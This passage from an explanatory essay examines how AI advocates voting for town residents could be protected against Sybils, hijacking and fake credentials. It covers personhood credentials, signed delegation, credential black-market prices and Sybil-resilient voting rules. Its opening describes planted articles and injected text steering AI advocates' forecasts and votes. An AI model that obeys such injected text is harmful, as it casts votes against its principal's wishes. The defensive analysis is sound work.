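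The idea of separating the texts comes from systems that answer questions using search results. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) proposes dividing the results into groups, having a model answer from each group alone and then combining the answers. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tests a version of this on AI forecasts, in which the model makes a forecast from each news article and the system takes the median. One planted article had almost no effect. When five of about seven forecasts came from planted articles, the outcome still changed 40–52% of the time, because those forecasts determined the median. Separate reading therefore protects a town against injections but not against Sybils, who can submit as many texts as they have identities.

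If the town needs a written policy and not just a yes or no, one model could draft several versions for the advocates to vote on. Injected text might produce a biased draft, but that draft would still need votes. The ballot should include the status quo, in case an attacker influences every draft.

Another option is to cap the combined weight of advocates that run on the same model. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of agents that answer questions together, and also scores each agent on its past and present answers. When some agents were malicious, the method reached 62% accuracy on mathematics problems, compared with 54% for the best alternative.

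A cap makes sense when the agents are only there to find the right answer. In a vote, it would reduce residents' influence just because they use a popular chatbot. It would be fairer for the organiser to record which model each advocate runs on. If someone later finds an injection that works on one of these models, the organiser can ask its users to confirm their votes, without giving anyone's vote less weight.

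## Checking that one real person stands behind each advocate

An organiser who counts advocates is really trying to count people. To do that, they need to establish four things about each advocate:

- A human stands behind it.
- That human has no other advocate in the same decision.
- That human is entitled to take part.
- That human authorised this advocate to act in this decision.

*Proof of personhood* is evidence that an account belongs to a real human who holds no other account, without necessarily identifying that person. In the vote on the street closure, it would stop a developer from registering a hundred advocates, but a hundred tourists could still register one each.

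None of these checks shows that an advocate still does what its principal wants. If the shopkeeper authorises her advocate on Monday and someone hijacks it on Tuesday, her authorisation is still valid and its vote still counts. Identity checks make Sybils harder to create, which may lead an attacker to choose hijacking instead.

| Method | Real human | No second advocate | Entitled to take part | Authorised this advocate |
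|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to people on a register | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU identity wallet | Yes | If the organiser can recognise a repeat | If it holds proof of residence | With a signature |
| Personhood credential | Yes | Yes, with a single issuer | If the issuer checks | No |
| World ID | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Vouching | Usually | Weak evidence | If the vouchers know | No |
| Fee or deposit | No | No | No | No |
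| Signed delegation | No | No | No | Yes |

The table assumes that people keep their letters, phones and keys to themselves. Some people let others use theirs, and this is the main attack that remains once the checks are in place.

### Letters to people on a register

The simplest method is for the town to mail a single-use code to each of the 1,000 residents on its register. Each resident enters their code when registering an advocate. The town already maintains the register, so this costs little more than postage. If the codes are long and random, nobody can guess them.

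Someone who opens other people's post can use the codes inside, and the town will find out only if the intended recipients complain. A register also leaves out people who have just moved in or have no fixed address. If one office keeps the records of both who received each code and what vote was cast with it, that office can look up anyone's vote, so the town should split these records between two offices.

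The town could also invite 200 residents by lot. An attacker can't choose whom the town invites, so fake accounts are useless unless they are on the register. But a smaller vote usually has a smaller margin. A typical draw would include 110 opponents and 90 supporters, so an attacker could reverse the result by hijacking 11 advocates, compared with 51 in the full vote. There is also about a 5% chance that the draw would contain a majority for the closure even without an attacker.

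### Government identity and the EU wallet

Many online services check identity by asking for a photo of a document and a selfie, but these have become weak evidence. NASCUS's *Dark Web Identity Trading in Cheap ‘Full Identity Packs’ Undermine Biometric Security* (2026) describes a study of 25 dark-web markets, where a package containing a high-resolution scan of an identity document, a matching selfie and personal data cost as little as $30 and could defeat standard checks. Criminals also get past live video checks with software that imitates a camera.

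These packages are cheap partly because so many scans have leaked. *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web* (McConvey, 2026) reported on one such collection in September. A town that collected 1,000 scans would expose its residents to the same risk of a leak and give them little protection in return.

The European Union's digital identity wallet replaces the scan with a phone app that holds digitally signed credentials. An authority checks the resident once, to a high standard, and issues the credentials. The resident then shares only the facts a service needs, and the service verifies the issuer's signature. For example, someone can prove they are over 18 without revealing their date of birth. A copied image is useless because an attacker needs the phone and a way to unlock it. If an authority issued proof of residence as a wallet credential, the town could use it to check who may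 vote. The town would have to ask for a credential that only people can hold, because businesses can have wallets too.

Few Europeans can use such a wallet in December 2026. Each member state must offer at least one by 24 December, and some private companies must accept them a year later, according to Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026). El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) reported that in late October only Italy, Greece and Denmark said they could meet the deadline. Six other countries had a test version, 17 said they were working on it, and Bulgaria said it would be late. In September, Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven* had described Italy, France and Finland as furthest along and reported that Sweden did not expect a release before 2028.

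A wallet may launch on time and still not be certified. In November, the European Commission's public list showed no certified national wallets, and one industry expert thought full certification could take until late 2027 (Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties*).

Germany plans to launch its EUDI Wallet on 2 January 2027, at first without pseudonymous logins. Biometric Update's *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap* also cites a study for the national consumer federation, which found that services could link a person's activity by comparing the signed credentials they receive. A German town that wanted to use the wallet in January would probably have to identify its voters to stop anyone from having a second advocate. It would also need to offer residents another way to take part, because using the wallet is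 voluntary.

### One use per decision without a trail

A *personhood credential* shows that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, require the issuer to give each eligible person at most one credential. They also require that the holder appear to each service under a different pseudonym that nobody can link to the others, even if the services and the issuer share their records. A government could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number, or an issuer could rely on biometrics or on people who vouch for each other.

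The proposal relied on the fact that AI systems in 2024 could not appear in person or break strong cryptography. These limits don't help if a real person obtains a credential honestly and then sells it.

A town can use the same idea to allow one advocate per person in each decision without being able to follow anyone from one decision to the next. Implementations differ, but a common method works as follows:

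1. The shopkeeper's phone generates a long random secret, *s*. The issuer checks that she has no credential yet and certifies the secret without seeing it.
2. The town publishes a label, *d*, for the decision on the street closure.
3. Her phone computes a tag, *t* = H(*s*, *d*). H is a one-way function, which always gives the same output for the same input but can't feasibly be run backwards.
4. The phone sends the tag with a *zero-knowledge proof*. This convinces the town that the tag comes from a certified secret and the right label, but reveals nothing else about the secret.
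5. The town stores the tag and rejects any further registration with the same one.

If the shopkeeper tries to register a second advocate, her phone produces the same tag, so the town rejects the registration. When the town later votes on a new car park, the label changes and so does her tag. Nobody without her secret can tell that the two tags belong to the same person.

Other information can still identify her. The platform may record her IP address, and an opinion that mentions deliveries to a shop on that street narrows down who could have written it. When someone reports a lost phone, the town should issue a new secret that works only for decisions that have not yet opened. Otherwise, someone could vote, report the phone lost and vote again.

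Accepting several issuers creates a bigger problem. Adler and colleagues favour a choice of issuers, so that no single one controls access. But if the town accepted three that don't compare their records, a resident could obtain three credentials and register three advocates. If 51 of the 450 supporters did this, they would add 102 votes and the closure would pass by 552 to 550. For a binding vote, the town needs either one issuer or a shared list that prevents duplicates.

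### World ID and its extension to agents

The best-known proof of personhood is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, a company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. A person looks into a device called the Orb, which photographs their irises and turns the images into an encrypted code. The system uses the code to recognise anyone who has already enrolled. Once enrolled, the person can prove to a website that they are a unique human without giving their name.

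The proof doesn't show where the person lives or whether they may vote there. Someone scanned in Cambodia would pass as easily as someone scanned in the town, so the town would need to combine World ID with a residence check. A letter with a code might be enough for both purposes without World ID.

Users pay nothing. A new version in April 2026 made it possible to charge the applications that rely on the ID, but World had not announced by 6 October that these fees had taken effect, according to Blockworks' *Worldchain Token Transparency Filing*.

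Access is a more serious obstacle, because residents have to find an Orb. Biometric Update reported in *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* that the company plans to reduce its presence in most markets and concentrate on five countries. It is also adapting the Orb for self-service use. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting iris data, and the Bavarian authority later found that it had broken European data protection law. World paused its Spanish operations again in 2026, according to HuffPost's *Worldcoin, el proyecto de Sam Altman que pagaba por escanear tu iris* (2026).

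In March 2026, World released AgentKit, which lets people extend their World ID to AI agents. Once someone registers an agent, participating websites can check that a unique human stands behind it. U.Today's *World Launches AgentKit Beta to Bring Human Identity Verification to AI Agents* explains that one person can register many agents, but websites can recognise that they belong to the same person. A voting platform must be able to do this if it is to accept only one agent per person. World's example of the problem, quoted in Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility*, is Moltbook, where a few people used large numbers of agents to distort what appeared popular.

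World opened AgentKit to more people in June (Unchained's *World expands AgentKit*). It is intended mostly for commercial uses, such as shopping and reservations, and in October the company added tools for banks (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). The company's product chief compared the mechanism to a power of attorney, according to The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity launches AgentKit for AI agents*. But a power of attorney normally sets out what the representative may do. Published descriptions of AgentKit explain how a website can confirm that a human backs an agent, but include much less about limiting the agent to one particular decision.

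### Vouching and payments

Some systems, such as BrightID and Proof of Humanity, ask people who know each other to vouch that an account is genuine. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) contrasts these with Idena, which gives participants a test designed so that only humans can pass. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) explains that vouching is appealing because it needs no government or company to certify everybody, and so avoids the question of who checks the certifier.

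The shopkeeper's neighbours can honestly vouch that she exists and runs a shop, but not that she has no second account under another name, known to a different group of friends. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) makes this objection and points out that a reputation normally rests on something people have seen someone do, whereas here the people vouching would have to confirm that something doesn't exist. Some systems make them stake money on their judgement, which encourages care but gives them no new information.

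Vouching also shuts out newcomers who know nobody, and it reveals people's friendships to the platform. An attacker who gets a few fake participants accepted can use them to vouch for more. In a small town, it might be better to hand out credentials at a single meeting, since nobody can stand in two queues at once. People who can't attend would need another way to get theirs.

Fees and deposits make Sybils more expensive but don't verify that a different person stands behind each advocate. They also usually cost honest participants more in total than they cost the attacker. If the town charges $10 per advocate, the attacker pays $1,010 for 101 Sybils, while the 1,000 residents together pay $10,000. To deter a developer who stands to gain $100,000 from the closure, the fee would have to be about $990. A deposit refunded after the vote would still require residents to have the money available,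 and the attacker would get it back too unless someone detected the fakes.

### Authorising the advocate

Once the platform has confirmed that the shopkeeper is a real resident, it still needs evidence that the advocate registered in her name is hers. The regulator in the South Coast case lacked this kind of evidence.

A *signed delegation* provides this evidence. The shopkeeper and her advocate each have a private key for making digital signatures and a public key for checking them. She signs a statement that lists the advocate's public key, the decision, what the advocate may do and when the permission ends. The advocate signs its vote with its own key and attaches her statement. The platform checks both signatures, the dates and the name of the decision, and rejects the vote if any check fails. She can sign under her pseudonym for that decision instead of her legal identity.

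*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes such a credential for trading. In its example, a user called Alice permits an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission lapses. The paper also separates ownership from delegation, so Alice remains accountable for the agent even when it has no current permission to act.

Payment systems have gone further. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's protocol for payments by agents ties the user's signature to a digital fingerprint of the particular transaction, and other researchers have added a rule that each authorisation works only once. In a vote, the shopkeeper could sign a fingerprint of the proposal's exact text. If the drafter later added a paragraph, even an invisible one, the fingerprint would change and her delegation would no longer be valid. This would not stop an injection that was already in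 the text when she signed.

The terms of the delegation determine how much a hijacker can do. If a participant authorises her advocate only to vote against a proposed closure, injected text can't turn that into a vote in favour, but the advocate then does little more than deliver her vote. If she authorises any vote on any proposal for a year, the advocate can act while she is away, as on Habermolt, but a hijacker can also use it to vote however they like. A reasonable compromise would let the advocate vote freely on minor matters but require a new signature from her for anything that would change the status quo.

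Technical standards for these checks are still at an early stage. *AI Identity* (2026) lists a concept paper from the American standards agency NIST, which was open for comment until April, and an initiative on agent standards that began in February. In August, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards as missing infrastructure. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) adds that no current standard can guarantee that AI voters are distinct entities, because anyone can copy an agent at almost no cost. A town can ignore how many copies of an agent each principal runs, as long as it counts principals and lets only one copy vote for each.

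### What 101 Sybils cost

An attacker who can't forge a credential can try to get a genuine one from somebody else. Published prices give a rough idea of the cost.

| What the attacker buys | Price for one | Price for 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Phone verification for a fake account, UK | $0.10 | $10.10 |
| Phone verification for a fake account, US | $0.26 | $26.26 |
| Phone verification for a fake account, Japan | $4.93 | $497.93 |
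| Verified World account, 2026 | from $0.50 | $50.50 |
| World ID credential, 2023 | from $30 | $3,030 |
| Identity scan with matching selfie, 2026 | from $30 | $3,030 |

The phone prices come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* and are averages for the year to July 2025. Sellers use large banks of SIM cards to receive the text messages that platforms send to confirm new accounts. The index behind the figures covers more than 500 platforms and 197 countries, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). Prices are high in Japan because of the cost of SIM cards and rules on photo identification, so regulation seems to raise the price.

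When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Even if an attacker used the worse seller and had to pay for failures, 101 American accounts would cost about $125. A platform that checks only phone numbers has almost no protection against anyone with a financial interest in the result.

The World prices are less reliable. In 2023, buyers in China were paying as little as $30 for credentials based on iris scans taken in Cambodia and Africa. The project acknowledged the trade but put it at "a few hundred instances", according to The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023). A screenshot shared by the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT showed accounts for as little as $0.50 each (CoinGape). *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water*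 (Basu, 2026) reported ZachXBT's allegations on 28 April. An asking price in a screenshot doesn't prove that the accounts worked or that 101 were available, so the two figures don't show that the price fell sixtyfold.

Checking residence matters far more than any of these price differences. In the example, all 1,000 residents vote, so a credential from Cambodia is useless and the attacker has to find sellers in the town. Buying a credential from an opponent of the closure shifts the margin by two votes, as hijacking an advocate does, so 51 would be enough. Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025) reported that at least 400,000 people in São Paulo had their irises scanned for about $105 each from November 2024 to February 2025. If 51 opponents sold their credentials for the same amount, the attack would cost $5,355.

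A developer could easily afford that, but it would be hard to keep secret. If one opponent in ten accepted the offer, the developer would have to approach about 510 of the 550, and a single complaint could start an investigation. Local knowledge protects the vote here more than cryptography does. In a national or global vote, an attacker can pick sellers from a much larger population, so a voting rule that tolerates some fakes becomes more important.

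### Stolen and rented credentials

Stolen and rented credentials need different defences. A victim of theft wants to know about it, so the town can send residents a letter whenever someone registers an advocate in their name. The town should not send this notice by phone or email, because the thief may control those accounts. A letter doesn't prevent rental, because a resident who rents out a credential already knows that someone else is using it.

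Renting someone's ID is less attractive if the buyer can't be sure of getting what they paid for. World lets people reclaim an ID with a second scan, so someone who has sold an account can take it back. A town could do something similar by letting residents privately replace their votes until voting closes. A seller could then take the money and change the vote back. This safeguard fails if the buyer keeps the seller's phone until the deadline or watches the seller vote at the last minute. World conceded in 2023 that its precautions could not fully prevent collusion.

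Some cases are also hard to classify. A man who sets up advocates for his elderly parents may be helping them take part or casting three votes himself. Either way, the platform receives three valid credentials and three valid signatures.

### Registration and reputation in ERC-8004

ERC-8004, a standard for recording AI agents on public blockchains, is a large test of letting anyone register and relying on reputation to expose the fakes. Anyone can register an agent, and any account can rate it except those of its owner and authorised operators. An owner can get around this restriction by opening a new account.

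In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service. Most of the rest were placeholders. On Ethereum, 48% of agents came from transactions that registered several at once.

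To find Sybils among the raters, the researchers traced which account had first sent money to each one. They flagged raters that shared a source, and these made up 73.5% of all raters on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A business that funds its customers' accounts could produce the same pattern, so a shared source doesn't prove a single owner. But raters in the largest groups also moved from agent to agent giving the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

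On Ethereum, the flagged ratings affected 26.4% of all rated agents, but 81.0% of those that offered a service. These are the agents people might want to use, so the overall figure understates the problem. On Base, the flagged ratings affected 96.2% of rated agents overall and at least 94% in every category. Removing the flagged ratings left 86.8% of the rated agents on Base with no ratings.

The median cost of a rating on Base was $0.0027, so 101 ratings would cost about 27 cents, plus the small expense of setting up the accounts. A single top rating was usually enough to raise an agent's score above 90 out of 100. Almost no ratings came with evidence that the rater had ever dealt with the agent.

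ERC-8004 does not run votes, and its designers never promised one account per person. They left Sybil protection to other services, which had not yet appeared. The study is still strong evidence against using open registration and ratings to decide who counts in a vote, because unverified accounts can build up each other's reputations. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting influence per principal instead of per account, which still requires establishing who the principals are.

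Reputation can work better when it is harder to fake. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) simulated 100 agents deciding which contributions to accept into a shared knowledge base. When many agents were unreliable, a system that included reputation-weighted voting made correct acceptances 80.7% of the time, compared with 74.0% for a simple majority. Hiding votes until everyone had committed to one contributed more to this gain than reputation did. Johnson left a full analysis of attacks, including Sybils, to later work.

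The system would also be unfair in a vote on preferences, because agents gain reputation partly by voting with the majority. If the shopkeeper were outvoted several times, her next vote would count for less, although she had done nothing wrong.

### Privacy, exclusion and the power of the issuer

Critics of identity checks say people will speak less freely if an organiser can connect their opinions to their names. Unlinkable credentials address this concern well, but they make some audits harder. If commenters had used pseudonyms, the South Coast district could not have contacted anyone about the comments. A register is a compromise in which the town publishes or privately checks who took part but keeps that list separate from the votes.

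Biometric checks carry a further risk, because nobody can replace their irises after a leak. Paying for scans also makes consent doubtful when the people who accept are short of money. EPIC's *Paying for iris scans* describes Worldcoin's payments as part of a growing market in personal data. World responds that its proofs reveal no personal information, which addresses what websites learn but not whether someone felt free to refuse the money. If a town already has a register, a biometric check adds too little to justify either risk.

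Excluding real people can change the result, just as an attack can. Suppose the town requires a recent smartphone, and this keeps out 4% of the closure's supporters and 22% of its opponents, who tend to be older. The proposal would then pass by 432 to 429, with no fake votes. The usual remedy is to offer several ways to take part, such as an app, a letter and a desk at the town hall. This works as long as each person is marked off on one shared register, so that nobody can take part once through each.

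Checks on participants cannot stop the issuer from refusing someone a credential or issuing extra ones to itself. If credentials are anonymous, the extra ones look like the rest. Publishing the total helps, because 1,101 credentials in a town of 1,000 residents would expose the fraud. But the issuer could keep the total within the number of residents by using the names of people who never applied. To catch that, each resident needs a way to check whether a credential exists in their name.

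## Choosing a voting rule that limits what fake votes can do

Even good identity checks let some fake votes through, because people sell credentials and issuers can create extra ones. Some voting rules make extra votes useless, but they also ignore almost everything that honest voters want. Rules that favour the status quo are more practical. They limit what fake votes can do, as long as identity checks keep the number of fakes low.

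### Why ordinary rules reward extra votes

A rule is *false-name-proof* if no voter ever gains by casting more than one vote. It satisfies *participation* if no voter ever gains by staying away. It is *neutral* if it treats all options alike, so that swapping the names of two options also swaps their results.

Conitzer (2008), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified every rule that has all three properties, including rules that rely on chance. They all work like this:

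1. With some fixed probability, the rule picks an option at random and ignores the votes.
2. Otherwise, it draws two options at random.
3. If every voter prefers the same one of the two, that option wins. If not, a fair coin decides between them.

The street closure has only two options, so a single dissenter among 1,000 residents would turn the decision into a coin toss. Extra votes are useless because each option then has a 50% chance whether the split is 999 to 1 or 550 to 450, which is also why no town would want the rule.

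Conitzer's theorem covers extra votes of any kind, including ones that differ from the voter's first. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, require less. Their rule only has to make identical copies useless, as when someone keeps reloading a web page and voting the same way. They prove that even this is impossible for a neutral rule that doesn't use chance. For the street vote, the proof goes as follows:

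1. The shopkeeper votes against the closure and then adds an identical second vote. By false-name-proofness, she likes the result without the second vote at least as much as the result with it.
2. Now suppose the second vote belongs to a neighbour with the same preferences. By participation, the neighbour likes the result with that vote at least as much as the result without it.
3. The two have the same preferences and are never indifferent between two options, so both results must be the same. A copy of an existing vote therefore never changes anything.
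4. It follows that 550 votes against 450 must give the same result as one vote against one. Suppose the closure wins at one against one. If the two options swap names, neutrality requires the street to stay open.
5. But there is still one vote on each side, and only the people casting them have changed places. Bonifacio and Fioravanti show, by replacing voters with copies one at a time, that the result can't depend on who casts which vote. The closure must therefore win again, which is a contradiction. The same happens if the street stays open at one against one.

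When there are more than two options, the last two steps rely on an older result that no voting rule without randomness can always treat all voters equally and all options equally.

Deleting duplicate ballots doesn't avoid the problem, because an attacker can submit slightly altered ballots instead of copies. One rule in the paper deletes duplicates when ballots cover several yes-or-no items, then passes any item supported by more than half of the remaining ballots. Suppose one ballot supports only a bus lane and another supports nothing. The bus lane fails because only half the ballots support it. If an attacker adds a ballot supporting the bus lane and a bench, the bus lane passes with two ballots out of three.

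These theorems explain why a voting rule can't replace identity checks. The software that counts the votes receives the same ballots from 101 Sybils as from 101 new residents, so it can't tell which voters are real without information from outside the vote. Any rule in which the number of votes affects the outcome therefore lets fake votes affect it too.

*Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) presents a false-name-proof rule for elections that charge for extra votes. The rule's chance of picking the majority's option approaches 100% as the electorate grows. But the chance is much lower if a rule must also withstand groups that share the cost of extra votes, as an organised campaign would.

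### Virtual votes for the status quo

A designer can avoid the impossibility by giving up neutrality. For example, a rule that passes a proposal only if everybody votes for it is false-name-proof and satisfies participation. But it is useless in practice because one opponent or one Sybil can block any change.

In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) look for a less extreme rule with two properties. *Safety* means that fake votes cannot move the outcome away from the status quo against the will of the real participants. *Liveness* means that real participants can change the status quo even if every fake vote is cast against the change. Safety is only worth having together with liveness, because a rule that always kept the status quo would be safe.

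Neither property requires extra votes to have no effect. The designer instead assumes that Sybils make up no more than a known share, σ, of all voters. If every real person votes, a proposal should need more than 1/2 + σ/2 of the votes. Suppose the town's list of 1,000 voters contains 850 residents and 150 Sybils. The closure would need more than 575 votes. Even if all 150 Sybils voted for it, it could pass only with the support of at least 426 residents, a majority of the 850. Once Sybils make up a third of the list, they can block a change that every resident wants. Computer networks that must reach agreement despite dishonest machines have a similar limit of one third.

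In real votes, many people stay away. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, deal with this by adding *virtual votes* for the status quo, equal in number to a fixed proportion, τ, of the votes cast. The organiser then applies a simple majority rule.

Let μ be the share of all voters who are real but absent. Both σ and μ are fractions of the whole list, including Sybils and absent people. In simplified form, the conditions are:

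- The rule is safe if τ ≥ (σ + μ) / (1 − μ).
- The rule is live if τ < (1 − 2σ − μ) / (1 − μ).

In numbers of votes, safety requires at least as many virtual votes as Sybils and absent people combined. In the worst case, every Sybil votes for the proposal and every absent person would have voted against it, so one virtual vote has to cancel each Sybil and another has to stand in for each absent opponent. Liveness requires fewer virtual votes than the number of real people who vote minus the number of Sybils. Both conditions can be met exactly when 3σ + 2μ < 1.

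Suppose 200 of the 850 residents don't vote. Then σ is 0.15, μ is 0.20, and 3σ + 2μ is 0.85, which is below the limit. The town receives 800 votes, 650 from residents and 150 from Sybils. It can add anything from 350 to 499 virtual votes. If it adds 400 (τ = 0.5), the total is 1,200 and the closure needs more than 600 to pass.

| Virtual votes | Votes needed, out of 800 | Residents needed if all Sybils support the proposal | Residents needed if all Sybils oppose it |
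|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 401 | 251 | 401 |
| 150 | 476 | 326 | 476 |
| 350 | 576 | 426 | 576 |
| 400 | 601 | 451 | 601 |
| 499 | 650 | 500 | 650 |

A majority of all residents is 426, so the first two rows are unsafe. With no virtual votes, 251 residents and the Sybils could close the street against the wishes of the other 599. The last column shows how safety makes the status quo harder to change. With 400 virtual votes and hostile Sybils, the closure needs 601 of the 650 residents who vote, or 92%. The rule is live only in the sense that residents could change the status quo if almost all of those voting agreed.

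The town could also accept a limited risk. With 150 virtual votes, the worst possible outcome is that the closure passes with the support of 326 of the 850 residents. This would have been the right result if 100 more residents had supported the closure. Meir and colleagues measure how unsafe a rule is by the number of extra supporters needed, as a share of all real people, which is about 12% here.

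The paper gives two examples of populations that the rule can supposedly handle: 20% Sybils with 20% absent, and 10% Sybils with 35% absent. In both, 3σ + 2μ equals exactly 1, which is on the boundary, not inside it. With 1,000 voters, the first example requires at least 400 virtual votes for safety and fewer than 400 for liveness. If the organiser adds 400, all 600 active residents can vote for a change and still only tie, which keeps the status quo.

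No other rule can do better, because different situations can produce the same count. Suppose there are 200 Sybils and 200 absent residents among the 1,000, and the count is 600 for the closure and 200 against. The 600 might all be residents and the 200 all Sybils, in which case liveness requires the closure to pass. But the 600 might be 400 residents and 200 Sybils. If the 200 absent residents agree with the 200 who voted against, residents are split 400 to 400, so safety requires the street to stay open. The rule depends only on the count, so it can't satisfy both requirements.

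### Random absence and the estimate of Sybils

The limit is less strict if the people who stay away are a random sample of the real population. Absent supporters and opponents then roughly cancel out, so virtual votes only have to offset the Sybils. Safety and liveness are both possible when 3σ + μ < 1. The town would then need only 150 virtual votes, and the closure would need the support of 476 of the 650 active residents if all the Sybils opposed it. In a finite population, safety is very likely but no longer certain, and it is most likely to fail when opinion is almost evenly split.

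Absence is often not random, for example when taking part requires a smartphone. An attacker who silences opponents' advocates also makes absence one-sided. A designer who expects attacks should therefore use the stricter limit.

The organiser usually knows how many people are absent, but has to estimate the share of Sybils. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking whether a random sample of voters are real, for example by looking at their Facebook profiles. This was reasonable in 2019, but a language model can now write a convincing profile, so contacting people by letter or in person would be safer.

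The sample also has to be large. If the town checks 200 voters and finds 30 Sybils, the true share of Sybils could be between about 11% and 21%. With 20% of voters absent, the rule works only if that share is below 20%. Overestimating the share keeps the rule safe but may make change impossible.

### A hijacked advocate counts twice

The following derivation extends Meir and colleagues' result to hijacked advocates, which their paper does not consider. It treats each hijacking as a Sybil plus an absent person, because the attacker controls a vote that counts and the principal's own wish is missing from the count.

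Suppose there are *n* real people, each with one advocate, and an attacker hijacks *h* of the advocates. Each hijacking counts as one absent person, the advocate's principal, and one Sybil, which casts the advocate's vote. The population in the formula is therefore *n* + *h*, and σ and μ both equal *h* / (*n* + *h*). Substituting these into 3σ + 2μ < 1 gives 5*h* < *n* + *h*, or *h* < *n*/4.

The limit for hijackings is therefore one quarter of advocates, compared with one third of all votes for Sybils. In a town of 1,000 residents who all vote, safety and liveness are both possible against up to 249 hijackings or 499 Sybils. These numbers differ by more than the fractions do because Sybils add to the total number of votes and hijackings don't.

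The quarter is a hard limit for any rule that receives only the count. Suppose 750 advocates vote for the closure and 250 against. If the attacker controls the 250 votes against, all the other residents want the closure. If the attacker instead controls 250 of the votes in favour, and the residents those advocates represent all oppose the closure, residents are split 500 to 500. The count is the same in both cases, so the rule must give the same result.

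The same reasoning covers a mixture of attacks. With *s* Sybils, *a* absent people and *h* hijacked advocates, the town needs at least *s* + *a* + 2*h* virtual votes for safety. It can have both safety and liveness if

*s* + *a* + 2*h* < *n*/2.

Here *n* is the number of real people, including those who are absent or whose advocates an attacker controls. Silenced advocates count as absent. The weights are the same as in the simple majority vote.

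To protect itself against 51 hijackings, the town would add 102 virtual votes to the 1,000 real ones, and the closure would need more than 551 votes to pass. An attacker who starts with 450 genuine supporters would then have to hijack 102 opponents' advocates, twice as many as before. But if a single supplier's model runs a quarter or more of the advocates, no voting rule can guarantee both safety and liveness against an attack that works on every advocate using that model.

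### When advocates vote for absent people

AI advocates can also make the vote safer by voting on behalf of people who would otherwise stay away. Meir and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no vote cast through a representative has the same effect as one cast in person. If every absent person had a faithful advocate, μ would fall to zero and the limit for Sybils would rise to one third.

In the town with 850 residents, 200 of them absent, safety and liveness are both possible against at most 224 Sybils. If faithful advocates vote for the 200, that limit rises to 424. The advocates also make it easier to change the status quo. With 150 Sybils and the fewest virtual votes that are safe, the closure needs the votes of 576 residents, with or without advocates, if every Sybil opposes it. That is 89% of the 650 who vote if there are no advocates, and 68% of all 850 if there are.

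Advocates for the 200 absent residents help as long as fewer than 100 of the advocates vote wrongly. This is because an absent person uses up one unit of the limit and a wrong vote uses up two, even if no attacker caused it. If the absent residents would have been a random sample, the advocates help only if fewer than 50 of them vote wrongly.

People who don't vote may not tell their advocates much either. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* models the view an AI representative expresses as falling, on average, between the person's own view and the AI's default. The less the person reveals, the closer that view is to the default, and a person who reveals nothing gets only the default.

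This could make the advocates err in the same direction. Suppose the 200 people have said nothing about the street, 110 of them oppose the closure, and the model supports it by default. All 200 advocates would vote for the closure, 110 of them wrongly, and the town would be better protected without these advocates. An advocate with no relevant information should therefore abstain.

### When the status quo is unjust

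Using virtual votes means treating a mistaken change as worse than a mistaken refusal to change. This makes sense if the current arrangement is tolerable and the change would be hard to undo, but it is much harder to defend if the current arrangement harms people.

Suppose the proposal is to make a dangerous crossing safe for blind residents. If the town adds 400 virtual votes to 800 real ones, the proposal needs slightly more than 75% of the real votes to pass. It would fail with 600 in favour and 200 against, even if the town had overestimated the threat and there were no Sybils. Blind residents would still be unable to cross safely because of a precaution against other people's fraud.

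Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that the status quo deserves a special place in a vote. In their view, organisers who offer only a closed list of changes have effectively vetoed it without asking anyone. Even when a country is writing a constitution after a dictatorship, Shapiro and Talmon want voters to be able to reject every draft and send the drafters back to work.

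This is a good argument for putting the status quo on the ballot, but not for giving it extra votes. The only reason to do that is the danger from fake votes. In the constitutional example, virtual votes would make it harder to adopt a constitution, and anyone who profited from the old disorder would welcome them.

The rule also gives defenders of the status quo a new way to cheat. They can register Sybils that are easy to detect, so that the organiser raises the estimate of σ and adds more virtual votes. If these Sybils also vote against the proposal, their votes add to the extra virtual votes.

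Whoever decides what counts as the status quo has a similar advantage. The street is now open to cars, so supporters of closing it need the larger majority. If the council closed it for a six-month trial and then treated the closure as the status quo, opponents would need the larger majority instead. The town should therefore name the status quo before any trial begins and keep to it until the vote.

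A town can reduce the downsides of caution in several ways. Better identity checks lower σ, so the town can use fewer virtual votes. For a decision that is easy to reverse, it can accept a small risk of an unsafe result. If a proposal wins most of the votes cast but fails because of the virtual votes, the town can look for fakes and vote again instead of treating the rejection as final.

### Several options and numerical scales

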